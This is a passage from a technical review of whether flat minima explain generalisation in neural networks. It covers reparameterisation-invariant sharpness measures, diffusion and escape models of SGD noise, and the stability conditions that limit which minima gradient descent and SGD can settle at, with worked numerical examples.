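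Kristiadi and colleagues handle coordinate changes by specifying the metric G, the matrix that defines the length of a small displacement, and measuring curvature by G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. If G changes along with the coordinates, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum stay the same. This holds for any valid metric, so it doesn't determine which one to use. With ordinary distance in a and b as the metric, the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) still have sharpness 2 and 100 in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries such as rescaling to future work.

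### What the objection refutes

The objection refutes any general rule that minima with lower raw sharpness generalise better. Rescaling a network that generalises well can make it sharper than any other chosen network without changing how well it generalises. Because networks that compute the same function can differ in raw sharpness, raw sharpness cannot by itself explain why that function does well on new data.

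Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among the minima that training reaches, since ordinary training does not multiply one layer's weights by a million and divide the next layer's by the same number. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge the observation that minima found by standard algorithms tend to be flatter when they generalise well. They conclude that a claim about flatness needs to specify the parameterisation.

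For claims about where SGD goes, the relevant parameterisation is the one in which it takes its steps. For example, the starting points (1, 0.9) and (10, 0.09) both give an output of 0.9 for input 1. After one step of GD with η = 0.01, the output is 0.902 from the first and 1.000 from the second. Equivalent networks therefore train differently, and their raw curvature accounts for the difference. Xu and colleagues show that arbitrarily sharp equivalents also exist for a wider class of continuous symmetries. They also prove that SGD in their model always ends at the same sharpness, although the set of minima includes arbitrarily sharp ones. Stating such a result requires a measure that distinguishes between equivalent settings.

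So the objection mainly concerns the third claim, that flatness is why networks generalise. It doesn't settle whether SGD's settings affect raw sharpness, or whether gradient noise causes any such effect.

### Perturbations scaled to each weight

One repair is to measure perturbations relative to the size of each weight. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

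They prove that this value stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that, at a minimum and for small ρ, the value is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. Averaging over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one replaces the largest eigenvalue with the trace. In the two-parameter example, every entry of this matrix is 1 at every minimum, so the largest eigenvalue and the trace both equal 2. The matrix is also the Hessian in logarithmic coordinates, because a fixed relative change in a weight is a fixed change in its logarithm.

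Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which symmetries of modern networks the measure covers. In ResNets, it covers rescaling between a batch normalisation layer and the convolution after it. In vision transformers, it covers multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant. (Queries and keys are the two sets of vectors that a transformer compares to decide which parts of its input to combine.)

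The adaptive measure does not cover symmetries that mix weights together. Xu and colleagues note that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a linear network leaves the output unchanged. For example, a linear network with two hidden units, input weights (a₁, a₂) and output weights (b₁, b₂) maps an input of 1 to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Setting both pairs to (1, 0) gives an output of 1, and so does setting both to (0.71, 0.71), which is a rotation of the hidden units. The rotation leaves the raw trace at 2 but changes the adaptive trace from 2 to 1, so only the adaptive trace depends on the parameterisation in this example. Queries and keys allow the same kind of mixing, because the network uses only their product.

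In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for numerical stability, which makes the invariance approximate. They also point out that bias parameters, which a network adds to its units' inputs, make the measure depend on shifts, and that scaling cannot remove this dependence. Adaptive sharpness also still falls as a classifier grows more confident, as raw sharpness does under cross-entropy. Andriushchenko and colleagues addressed this by normalising the output scores, but still found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with test error.

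### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derive a measure from how the loss responds to changes in a layer's input features. Suppose a layer multiplies features φ by a weight matrix W. Changing the features to φ + Aφ, for a small matrix A, has the same effect as changing the weights to W + WA. Robustness to small relative changes in the features is therefore a kind of flatness in W. To second order, averaging over random rotations A gives a loss increase proportional to

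κ = Σₛ,ₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ)

where wₛ is row s of W and Hₛₜ is the block of second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. A low κ means a flat minimum. If we treat b as the layer in the two-parameter example, κ = b² · a² = 1 at every minimum.

Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers, and to rescaling single neurons except those that supply the features φ. Suppose a network trained with squared error outputs the weighted sum of two features, each equal to 1 and with weight 1. Then κ = ‖w‖²‖φ‖² = 2 · 2 = 4. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises κ to 1.01 · 101, or about 102. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) cites neuron-wise rescaling as a reason to consider the general problem unsolved. Petzka and colleagues correct for rescaling of the feature neurons by first dividing each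 feature by its spread over the training examples.

The measure applies to one layer at a time, so it can miss sharp directions elsewhere in the network. The theory linking it to generalisation also assumes that small changes in the features do not change the correct label. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) adapts the measure to convolutional layers and derives an exact formula for the Hessian trace of the last convolutional layer.

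### Curvature relative to the Fisher information

A more ambitious repair measures curvature per unit of change in the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix is

G = E[∇log p(y|x; θ) ∇log p(y|x; θ)ᵀ]

where p(y|x; θ) is the probability the network gives to output y for input x. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta define sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). At a minimum, a change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel.

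They also present a theorem that SGD favours minima where this sharpness is low. They model SGD as continuous motion with noise covariance proportional to G, and derive a long-run probability density proportional to exp(−BL/η). Partway through training, the diagonal entries of the noise covariance and of G were nearly proportional, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.984, which gives the assumption about the shape of the noise some support.

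However, the definition requires G to be invertible, and in networks with spare parameters it usually isn't. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves every prediction unchanged, G has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Rescaling two ReLU layers provides such a direction, so G is not invertible in the networks that the objection is about. Kristiadi and colleagues make the same point about networks with more parameters than they need. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of G, but they note that the resulting matrix no longer measures the change in predictions.

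Leaving out the zero directions does not help much either. For squared error at interpolation, G computed on the training inputs equals H, up to a constant set by the assumed noise in the outputs. If that constant is 1, tr(G⁻¹H) over the remaining directions equals the number of those directions. This number is 1 at every minimum of the two-parameter example and n at every minimum of the kind Cooper described, so it can't be used to distinguish between minima in either case.

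The theorem has further problems:

- **Separated minima.** It assumes that loss barriers separate the minima. In a connected set of minima det H is zero, and the formula for a minimum's share of probability divides by the square root of det H.
- **Noise at zero loss.** It assumes that gradient noise remains at minima with zero training loss, where it in fact vanishes.
- **The density.** Substituting the proposed density into the paper's own balance equation gives G∇L = 2∇L. This holds in all directions only if G is twice the identity matrix.
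- **The role of G.** Integrating the density around a minimum gives a probability proportional to (det H)^(−1/2), without G. Ahmed and colleagues bring G in by multiplying and dividing by the same factor, and acknowledge that the probability depends only on H in this approximation.

Even if we accept the density, the result is a preference for low raw curvature, which the Fisher measure was meant to replace. The paper's generalisation bound is also a problem, because it has tr(G⁻¹H) in a denominator and so gets tighter as sharpness rises, although the paper interprets it the opposite way.

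The experiments use only the diagonal of G, with damping. In the batch-size runs, the resulting sharpness stayed roughly proportional to the raw trace, so the Fisher correction hardly affected that comparison. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to G being similar in all directions, but a damping constant much larger than the entries of G would have the same effect. Rescaling layers still changed their estimate, though less than it changed the raw trace. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) left out an earlier Fisher-based measure because computing it was not feasible for the study's networks and data sets.

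### A proxy that changes when the network does not

Even an invariant definition can lose its invariance when researchers replace it with something easier to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a common substitute for the relative flatness of a classifier's last layer. For features h, weights W with one row per class, and predicted probabilities p, the substitute is

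‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

The proxy is a valid upper bound on the exact relative flatness. But adding the same vector to every row of W can make the proxy grow without limit while leaving the exact value unchanged. It also changes no prediction, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores.

The size of the error depends on how the weights are stored. A standard convention subtracts one class's row from every row, which sets that class's own row to zero. This doubles the proxy on average, compared with weights whose average row is zero. The error was much smaller in five image classifiers whose weights were left as trained. The proxy started 10 to 12% too high, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the excess towards zero.

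The problem is more serious when the proxy is part of the training objective. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, shifting one network's weights in each pair to make its proxy 100 times as large. After one training step with the proxy in the objective, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In all five pairs of fully trained ResNets, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more. Subtracting the average row from W before computing the proxy removed the differences, apart from rounding error. These tests show that adding the proxy to the objective is not the same as optimising a property of the function. Because the 100-fold increase is artificial, they do not show that ordinary training goes this far wrong.

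The proxy has been used to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss by much, but the published guarantee contains a separate error. It assumes that each example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the average loss, which is true at interpolation but not in general. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, two with one label and one with the other. Their gradients cancel on average, but none is zero. A 1% change in the input then raises the loss on one example by over 210 times what the formula allows.

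These flaws matter because other researchers had tested whether flatness causes generalisation by using the proxy to train networks away from flat solutions. In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, such training reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after the proxy was removed and the optimiser settings changed as scheduled. Opazo concludes that the experiments leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. Centring the rows does not resolve this question, because it corrects the proxy for only this one symmetry. In networks trained on modular addition, the centred proxy was still more than 100 times the exact value.

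## Does gradient noise drive SGD out of sharp minima?

Keskar and colleagues explained their batch-size results by supposing that gradient noise pushes SGD out of the basins of sharp minima. Physics has a well-developed theory of how a particle shaken at random by heat escapes from a valley. The particle eventually crosses the ridge into the next valley, after an average time that depends on the height of the ridge and the strength of the shaking. Several groups have applied this theory to SGD, with the central idea that gradient noise is stronger near sharp minima.

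### SGD as a diffusing particle

The random part of one SGD step has covariance of about η²K/B, where K is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. If each step lasts η units of time, the noise adds up to a covariance of ηK/B per unit of time, while the gradient moves the parameters by about −∇L. If the steps are small, the path of SGD resembles the continuous path described by a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

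dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηK(θ)/B) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, the standard model of a randomly jostled particle. The first term moves the parameters downhill and the second adds random noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the approximation holds in a weak sense, meaning that it matches averages over many runs of SGD but not necessarily individual runs.

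The equation treats the noise as Gaussian, which is reasonable if a batch averages over enough examples. In a single direction where the noise has constant variance 2D per unit of time, the particle's position settles into a probability density proportional to exp(−L/D), so D acts as a temperature. For SGD, D is η/(2B) times the variance of the examples' gradients in that direction.

### Why the noise follows the curvature

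The link between K and the Hessian H comes from classical statistics. Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy −log p. With g as the gradient of this loss on one example, its matrix of second derivatives is

ggᵀ − ∇²p/p

If the labels are drawn from the network's own probabilities, the second term averages to the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1. So H equals the average of ggᵀ. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the average of ggᵀ is also K. The noise covariance K/B is therefore H/B.

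*A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The entries of the noise covariance correlated with those of H/B at up to 0.999. On a second data set, the noise covariance was about 1.004 times H/B.

The derivation has a gap, however. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that training labels do not come from the network's probabilities. Each training example has one fixed label, so the condition would require the network to give that label a probability of exactly 1. This would require infinitely large weights, and the gradients and the noise would then be zero. They also argue that K = H cannot be a general law, because doubling the loss function doubles H but quadruples K.

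They derive a different relation, in which K follows the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples, while H is the average of the Hessians themselves. To test it, they measured both matrices along the 1,000 most curved directions of single fully connected layers. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. An exponent above 1 would make the noise in sharp directions even stronger than the H/B rule predicts.

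Squared error shows what happens as the loss approaches zero. Let fᵢ be the network's output on example i, rᵢ its error, and ½rᵢ² the loss. At a minimum,

K = (1/n) Σ rᵢ² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

H = (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

If the errors are small and similar in size, K is about 2L · H. The noise has the shape of the Hessian, but its strength shrinks in proportion to the loss. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II*, uses formulas of this kind to argue that the Hessian rule captures the important directions near a minimum but not the fact that the noise disappears. Wojtowytsch also objects to applying the rule at other points where the gradient is zero. At a saddle, the lowest point on the ridge between two valleys, H has a negative eigenvalue, which no covariance matrix can have.

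### Noise of equal strength and different shape

The shape of the noise can matter even when its total strength stays the same. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that, starting from a minimum, the expected loss rises over a short time t by about

(t/2) · Tr(HΣ)

where Σ is the covariance that the noise adds per unit of time. Noise along a flat direction leaves the loss unchanged, and noise along a steep direction raises it quickly. Suppose 100 of a network's 11,330 directions are equally curved and the rest are flat. Noise confined to the curved directions then raises the loss 113 times as fast as noise of the same total strength spread over all directions.

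Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on a network with 11,330 parameters, trained on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures from Fashion-MNIST and 200 with random labels. They first ran full-batch GD for 3,000 steps, reaching a sharp minimum with nearly zero loss. From there they continued with either SGD at a batch size of 20 or full-batch gradients plus artificial noise of various shapes. All runs used a learning rate of 0.07, and most of the artificial noise had the same average squared length as SGD's noise.

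SGD left the sharp minimum and reached a flatter one with better test accuracy. So did the runs whose artificial noise followed the leading directions of H or K, including one with noise only along the steepest direction. Runs stayed at the sharp minimum when the noise was equal in every direction, or when it had the right variance for each parameter but no correlations between parameters. SGD showed a similar advantage over these two kinds of noise when Zhu and colleagues trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers.

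The learning rate was the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that gradient noise can lower sharpness and that the noise is effective because it aligns with the curvature. It is weaker evidence that SGD escapes over a barrier. Tr(HΣ) describes how fast the loss begins to rise, not whether SGD crosses a barrier, and SGD may have left its starting point by a route without one. A barrier is certain to exist only in a two-parameter toy loss with one narrow and one wide basin, where runs with noise along the steepest direction reached the wide basin most often.

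### How long an escape takes

Consider a minimum with curvature λₐ in the direction of escape and a saddle with negative curvature of size λ_b. Let ΔL be the barrier, the difference in loss between them. For uniform injected noise with temperature D, the average escape time in one dimension is

τ = 2π/√(λₐλ_b) · exp(ΔL/D)

This is a case of the Eyring–Kramers law, which *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses to explain why barriers trap SGD when its noise is weak. The curvature of the minimum affects the escape time only through a square root. If two minima have curvatures 1 and 10 and equal barriers, the particle takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long to leave the flatter one at any temperature.

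Under the H/B rule, the temperature near the minimum is ηλₐ/(2B), so it is ten times as high at the minimum with curvature 10. Xie and colleagues derive the corresponding escape time for SGD:

τ = (2π/λ_b) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · (s/λₐ + (1 − s)/λ_b) ]

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the climb to which the minimum's temperature applies, and the saddle's temperature applies to the rest. Because λₐ is now inside the exponential, SGD's preference for flat minima is exponential in 1/λₐ, whereas under uniform noise it is only polynomial in the curvature.

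Suppose η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.01, s = 0.5 and λ_b = 1. Time is η times the number of steps, so one unit of time is ten steps.

| Batch size | Time to leave the sharp minimum (λₐ = 10) | Time to leave the flat minimum (λₐ = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 (190 steps) | 46 (460 steps) | 2.5 |
| 100 | 376,000 (3.8 million steps) | 3 billion (30 billion steps) | 8,100 |

If a particle moves back and forth between two valleys for long enough, the time it spends in each is proportional to how long it takes to escape. It would therefore spend about 71% of its time in the flat valley at B = 10 and 99.99% at B = 100. But at B = 100, leaving even the sharp valley takes 3.8 million steps, or about 7,500 passes through a training set of 50,000 examples. Larger batches therefore strengthen the long-run preference for flatness but make it take too long to appear in practice. Xie and colleagues accordingly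 attribute the sharp minima found in large-batch training to networks staying trapped near them.

The formula holds only when the barrier is high compared with the temperature. Xie and colleagues suggest a ratio ΔL/D above 6. In the example, this ratio is 0.2 for the sharp minimum and 2 for the flat one at B = 10, and 2 and 20 at B = 100, so only the flat minimum at B = 100 meets the condition. At B = 10, the average rise in loss from fluctuations around the sharp minimum would be ηλₐ/(4B) = 0.025, which is more than the barrier, so the particle would not stay in this valley at all. The table shows how strongly escape depends on batch size, but most of its entries are not reliable estimates.

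The derivation also assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, and that the particle's distribution inside the valley settles before the particle escapes. At the saddle, the derivation replaces the negative eigenvalue of H with its absolute value to get a valid covariance, the step Wojtowytsch objects to.

### Tests of the escape formula

Xie and colleagues trained two-layer networks with ten hidden units on four data sets, then measured how many steps SGD took to leave the neighbourhood of the solution, repeating each measurement 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to B, 1/η and 1/sharpness, as the formula predicts. When they injected uniform noise, the escape rate was proportional to the sharpness measure instead of exponential in its inverse.

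The design limits what these results show about real valleys. The neighbourhood was a box in which each parameter could move by up to 0.05, and Xie and colleagues did not know which valleys it contained. Leaving the box therefore need not mean crossing a barrier.

Second, they varied sharpness by replacing L(θ) with L(√k θ), which multiplies the Hessian by k. In terms of φ = √k θ, one SGD step on the new loss with learning rate η is exactly one step on the old loss with learning rate kη. The sharpness test is therefore another version of the learning-rate test, and does not compare a sharp and a flat minimum of the same loss.

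### When SGD settles on a valley

The formula seems to conflict with the batch-size experiments. It predicts a stronger long-run preference for flat minima with large batches, yet training with small batches ends in flatter minima. Yang and colleagues explain the discrepancy by when SGD stops moving between valleys, an event they call freezing.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on MNIST using SGD with learning rate η = 0.05 and batch size B = 50. At successive times, the network was copied and the copy was trained further with full-batch GD. Without gradient noise, each copy descended into the valley where SGD had been at the switch. Flatness was measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

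Yang and colleagues judged whether two copies had ended in the same valley by comparing which test images the copies misclassified. They defined the freezing time as the earliest switching time after which all copies made similar errors. On average over 20 runs, switching later led to flatter solutions with lower test loss until about the freezing time. Delaying the switch beyond that made less difference.

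They then repeated the experiment for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. The freezing time, measured as η times the number of steps, increased with η/B. Stronger noise also led to flatter final solutions that lay further apart. Test accuracy varied only weakly, so the experiment provides more evidence about which solutions SGD reaches than about how well they generalise.

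A two-valley model reproduces this pattern. One coordinate, y, tracks the progress of training, and the other runs across a ridge between a sharp and a flat valley of equal depth. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. As y increases, both valleys become flatter and the ridge becomes higher, so crossings become rarer until they stop.

In this model, more noise weakens the preference for the flat valley at a fixed y, just as a smaller batch does in the worked example. But it also delays freezing until y is larger, where the preference is stronger. The delay has the larger effect, so the probability of ending in the flat valley rises with the noise. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with 2,000 simulations for each setting, half starting in each valley.

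The switching experiment is closer to real training than a calculation of long-run probabilities, and it explains why an early noisy phase could matter. But its measure of flatness is imperfect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling between layers accounts for part of the flattening during the full-batch phase. They also compared the copies at a fixed time rather than at the same training loss, so differences in confidence may also affect the measured flatness.

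The model's assumption that valleys get flatter as training proceeds does not always hold. In the large-batch runs of Keskar and colleagues, sharpness rose as the loss fell.

### Minima without barriers between them

Escape theories assume that a loss barrier separates minima. Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that paths of nearly constant loss connect minima. Along these paths the barrier height ΔL is close to zero, so the escape formula cannot explain why SGD would prefer the minimum at one end to the minimum at the other.

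Xie and colleagues cite this finding and answer that SGD hardly diffuses along flat paths, because under the H/B rule a direction with no curvature has no noise. They therefore apply their formula only to paths that cross a saddle. This is consistent, but it leaves out any slow drift along the path that noise in the steep directions might cause.

Experimenters can easily mistake connected minima for separate ones. Yang and colleagues found loss barriers when they interpolated between the solutions of different runs, but another path between the same solutions might have no barrier. For example, with the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)², the loss rises to 2.05 along the straight line between the minima (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), but stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, which also joins them.

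SGD does not need a rare fluctuation to leave a basin if there is a downhill or level route out. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* describes noise as a poor way to escape a bad basin, because large fluctuations can also move the parameters to regions of higher loss.

### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

A more basic problem is that the H/B rule does not account for gradient noise vanishing at interpolation. The escape formula can therefore describe SGD only while some training error remains.

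Wojtowytsch studied a model without this defect, in which the noise is equal in all directions and its variance is proportional to the loss. If the noise is above a threshold, the model's long-run density is a negative power of the loss. The threshold is lower when the loss curves in more directions. Just above the threshold, the distribution concentrates on the set of minima and gives more probability to the flatter ones. Wojtowytsch expects SGD to converge to a minimum near its starting point when the noise is below the threshold.

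In this model the density at a minimum is proportional to the integral of (νᵀHν)^(−c/2) over all unit vectors ν in the c curved directions, so the preference for flat minima is not exponential. Writing a Gaussian integral in polar coordinates shows that this integral equals a constant divided by the square root of the product of the c nonzero eigenvalues of H. The density is therefore the same as for weak uniform noise, although Wojtowytsch interprets it as favouring a different kind of flatness.

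The theorem does not cover typical networks. It requires the set of minima to be bounded and the loss to grow faster than quadratically far from that set. Real gradient noise also acts in relatively few directions. Wojtowytsch proves that the process reaches its long-run distribution only under restrictive conditions, and notes that an SDE may describe SGD well for a limited time but not in the long run.

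*Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee, 2026) proves that when the loss grows like rᵐ at distance r from a minimum, SGD with a small constant learning rate η spreads over a distance proportional to η^(1/m). For η = 0.0001, this distance is 0.01 at a quadratic minimum (m = 2) and 0.1 at a flatter, quartic one (m = 4), up to constant factors. When m is above 2, the distribution of SGD's position is generally not Gaussian, so the quadratic approximation in the escape formula would give the wrong fluctuations. The theorem assumes a convex loss and noise that persists at the minimum. It describes SGD's movement around a single flat minimum, so it doesn't show which of several minima SGD will end up in.

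### Heavy-tailed noise

The SDE also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the noise is heavy-tailed, with occasional jumps far larger than Gaussian noise would be likely to produce. If so, SGD could jump over a barrier instead of climbing it in many small steps, and the exponential escape formula would not apply.

Xie and colleagues reply that the evidence for heavy-tailed noise came from pooling the noise values of all parameters as if they were samples from one distribution. If the variances differ widely between parameters, the pooled values look heavy-tailed even when each parameter's noise is Gaussian. When they compared the noise across batches, its length approximately followed the distribution expected for Gaussian noise, both for a network on MNIST and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise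 and Dynamics* also reports noise with finite variance.

The reply is convincing for moderate batches but less so for very small ones. Xie and colleagues say their analysis holds at least for batch sizes above 16, but their main network tests of sharpness and learning rate used a batch size of 1. The escape times still followed the predicted pattern, which suggests that the pattern does not depend much on the noise being Gaussian. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes the nature of the noise as still under discussion.

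### Steps that are too long for the model

Useful learning rates may be too large for a continuous-time description of SGD. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) note that the formal justification for the SDE approximation covers only tiny learning rates, whereas finite ones are important for good generalisation in practice. A direct experimental check seemed computationally infeasible, so they developed a more efficient simulation method that provably converges to the SDE.

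*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) simulated an SDE with steps one-tenth as long as SGD's and noise that depended on the training loss. The simulations qualitatively matched SGD's training and test losses. However, the paper chose a constant in the noise separately for each setting to reproduce SGD's training dynamics, so the agreement is not an independent check. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites other work on possible deviations when η/B is large.

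With full batches, the SDE's noise term is zero, so the equation describes a smooth descent that never leaves a minimum, however sharp. But actual GD takes finite steps, and if they are long enough, it can leave the neighbourhood of a sharp minimum without noise, as in the two-parameter example.

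## At which minima can SGD remain?

The stability account of SGD builds on this effect of finite steps, so it relies on neither a barrier nor a continuous-time limit. It concerns which minima training could settle at after coming very close to them.

### The limit for full-batch gradient descent

Near a minimum with curvature λ along some direction, the loss at distance x is about ½λx² and its gradient is λx. One GD step therefore gives

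x ← (1 − ηλ)x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, this limit is 20. If the curvature is 15, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, while at 25 it lands 1.5 times as far away. At exactly 20, GD alternates between x and −x.

With many parameters, the displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian H changes separately, so the sharpness determines whether GD can stay. Along directions with zero curvature, each step multiplies the displacement by 1, so GD neither returns nor moves away. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove under mild conditions that these directions do not change the stability criterion on a connected set of minima. From a random starting point, GD has some chance of converging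 near a given minimum if that minimum's sharpness is below 2/η, and none if it is above.

In the two-parameter example, η = 0.1 excludes the minimum (10, 0.1), whose sharpness is 100, because each step multiplies a small displacement by −9. It allows (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25 and the factor is 0.575. The allowed minima run along the curve from (4.47, 0.22) through (1, 1) to (0.22, 4.47). Raising η to 0.5 lowers the sharpness limit to 4, which excludes (2, 0.5) as well.

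After leaving a sharp minimum, training may diverge rather than reach a flatter one. If GD starts at (10, 0.101) with η = 0.1, the error ab − 1 goes from 0.01 to −0.09, 0.81, −7.3 and 62, and training diverges. With η = 0.038, GD converges to a flatter minimum, as Wang and colleagues proved. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) cites proofs that GD on this loss can converge for learning rates up to 4/λ, which is 0.04 here. Gan also proves that, for a family of other loss functions of ab, GD started beside a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η drifts to one with sharpness just below 2/η.

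### Differences in curvature between examples

SGD has to satisfy a stricter condition to remain at a minimum. Wu, Ma and E (2018) derived this condition for minima at interpolation in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. They call a minimum linearly stable if, when the loss is replaced by its quadratic approximation, SGD's average squared distance from the minimum stays within a fixed multiple of its starting value.

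Take a single parameter x and suppose that every example's loss is lowest at x = 0. Let a now stand for the mean curvature of the examples' losses and s for its standard deviation across examples. A batch whose mean curvature is c changes x to (1 − ηc)x. Averaged over batches, the factor is 1 − ηa, the same as for GD. But the average of its square is (1 − ηa)² plus η² times the variance of c. For B examples drawn from n without replacement, this variance is s²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)). The minimum is therefore stable if and only if

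(1 − ηa)² + η²s²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) ≤ 1

Suppose η = 0.1, a = 10 and s = 20, as when one example in five has curvature 50 and the others have zero curvature. GD reaches the minimum in one step, because 1 − ηa = 0. For SGD with large n, each step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by 4/B, so the batch must have at least 4 examples to keep that average from growing. With a batch of one, a flat example leaves x unchanged and a steep one sends it to −4x, so the average squared distance is multiplied by 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 16 = 4.

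Wu, Ma and E call s the non-uniformity of a minimum. Two equally sharp minima can differ in non-uniformity, so sharpness alone does not determine whether SGD is stable at a minimum. They constructed a loss from two examples with minima at x = 0 and x = 1, both with a mean curvature of 2. At x = 0, each example has curvature 2, but at x = 1, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7, GD is stable at both minima. SGD with a batch size of one is stable at x = 0, but near x = 1 its mean squared distance from the minimum grows 1.75-fold per step. When they started SGD 0.00001 away from x = 1, it ended at x = 0.

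With many parameters, s² becomes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/n)Σᵢ Hᵢ² − H², where Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i. Requiring each part of the condition to hold separately gives two simple limits:

- Sharpness can be at most 2/η.
- Non-uniformity can be at most about √B/η when B is much smaller than n.

A higher learning rate lowers both limits, whereas a smaller batch lowers only the limit on non-uniformity.

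These limits correctly predicted when a real network would leave a minimum. Wu, Ma and E used GD with η = 0.1 to fit a network to 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and another 200 with random labels. GD reached a minimum with sharpness 19.9 and non-uniformity 51.7. They then continued training from that minimum with other settings.

| Continued with | Limit on sharpness | Limit on non-uniformity | Left the minimum? |
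|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 100 | 20 | about 100 | No |
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 4 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| GD, η = 0.3 | 6.7 | None | Yes |
| GD, η = 0.5 | 4 | None | Yes |

Either longer steps or stronger noise was thus enough to make training leave the minimum. It left within a few iterations, whereas noise takes exponentially long to push a particle over a high barrier. In a similar experiment by Zhu and colleagues, SGD left a sharp minimum that GD had found. This too may have happened because the minimum was unstable for SGD, rather than because noise pushed it over a barrier.

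### Why noise limits sharpness too

The theory so far implies only that a smaller batch forces SGD towards minima where the examples have similar curvature. Wu, Ma and E found that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the many networks they trained, which would explain why small batches also led to flatter minima. But they point out that this correlation does not follow from their theory.

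Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, derive a direct limit on curvature from the structure of the noise. They start from the rough relation K ≈ 2L · H for squared error near interpolation, and measure how closely the gradient covariance K follows it by the alignment factor

μ = Tr(KH) / (2L‖H‖²)

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If K = 2L · H exactly, then μ = 1. With one parameter, μ = s²/a², so a lower bound on μ means that non-uniformity has to be large wherever curvature is large.

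The noise in one step has covariance η²K/B. On a quadratic loss, it raises the expected loss by

½ · (η²/B) · Tr(HK) = (η²μ‖H‖²/B) · L

The rest of the step cannot bring the loss below zero. The expected loss after the step is therefore at least η²μ‖H‖²/B times the loss before it. If this multiplier stays above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. A stable minimum where μ is at least μ₀ must therefore satisfy

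‖H‖ ≤ (1/η) · √(B/μ₀)

In the one-parameter case with a = 10 and s = 20, μ is 4 and the bound again requires a batch size of at least 4.

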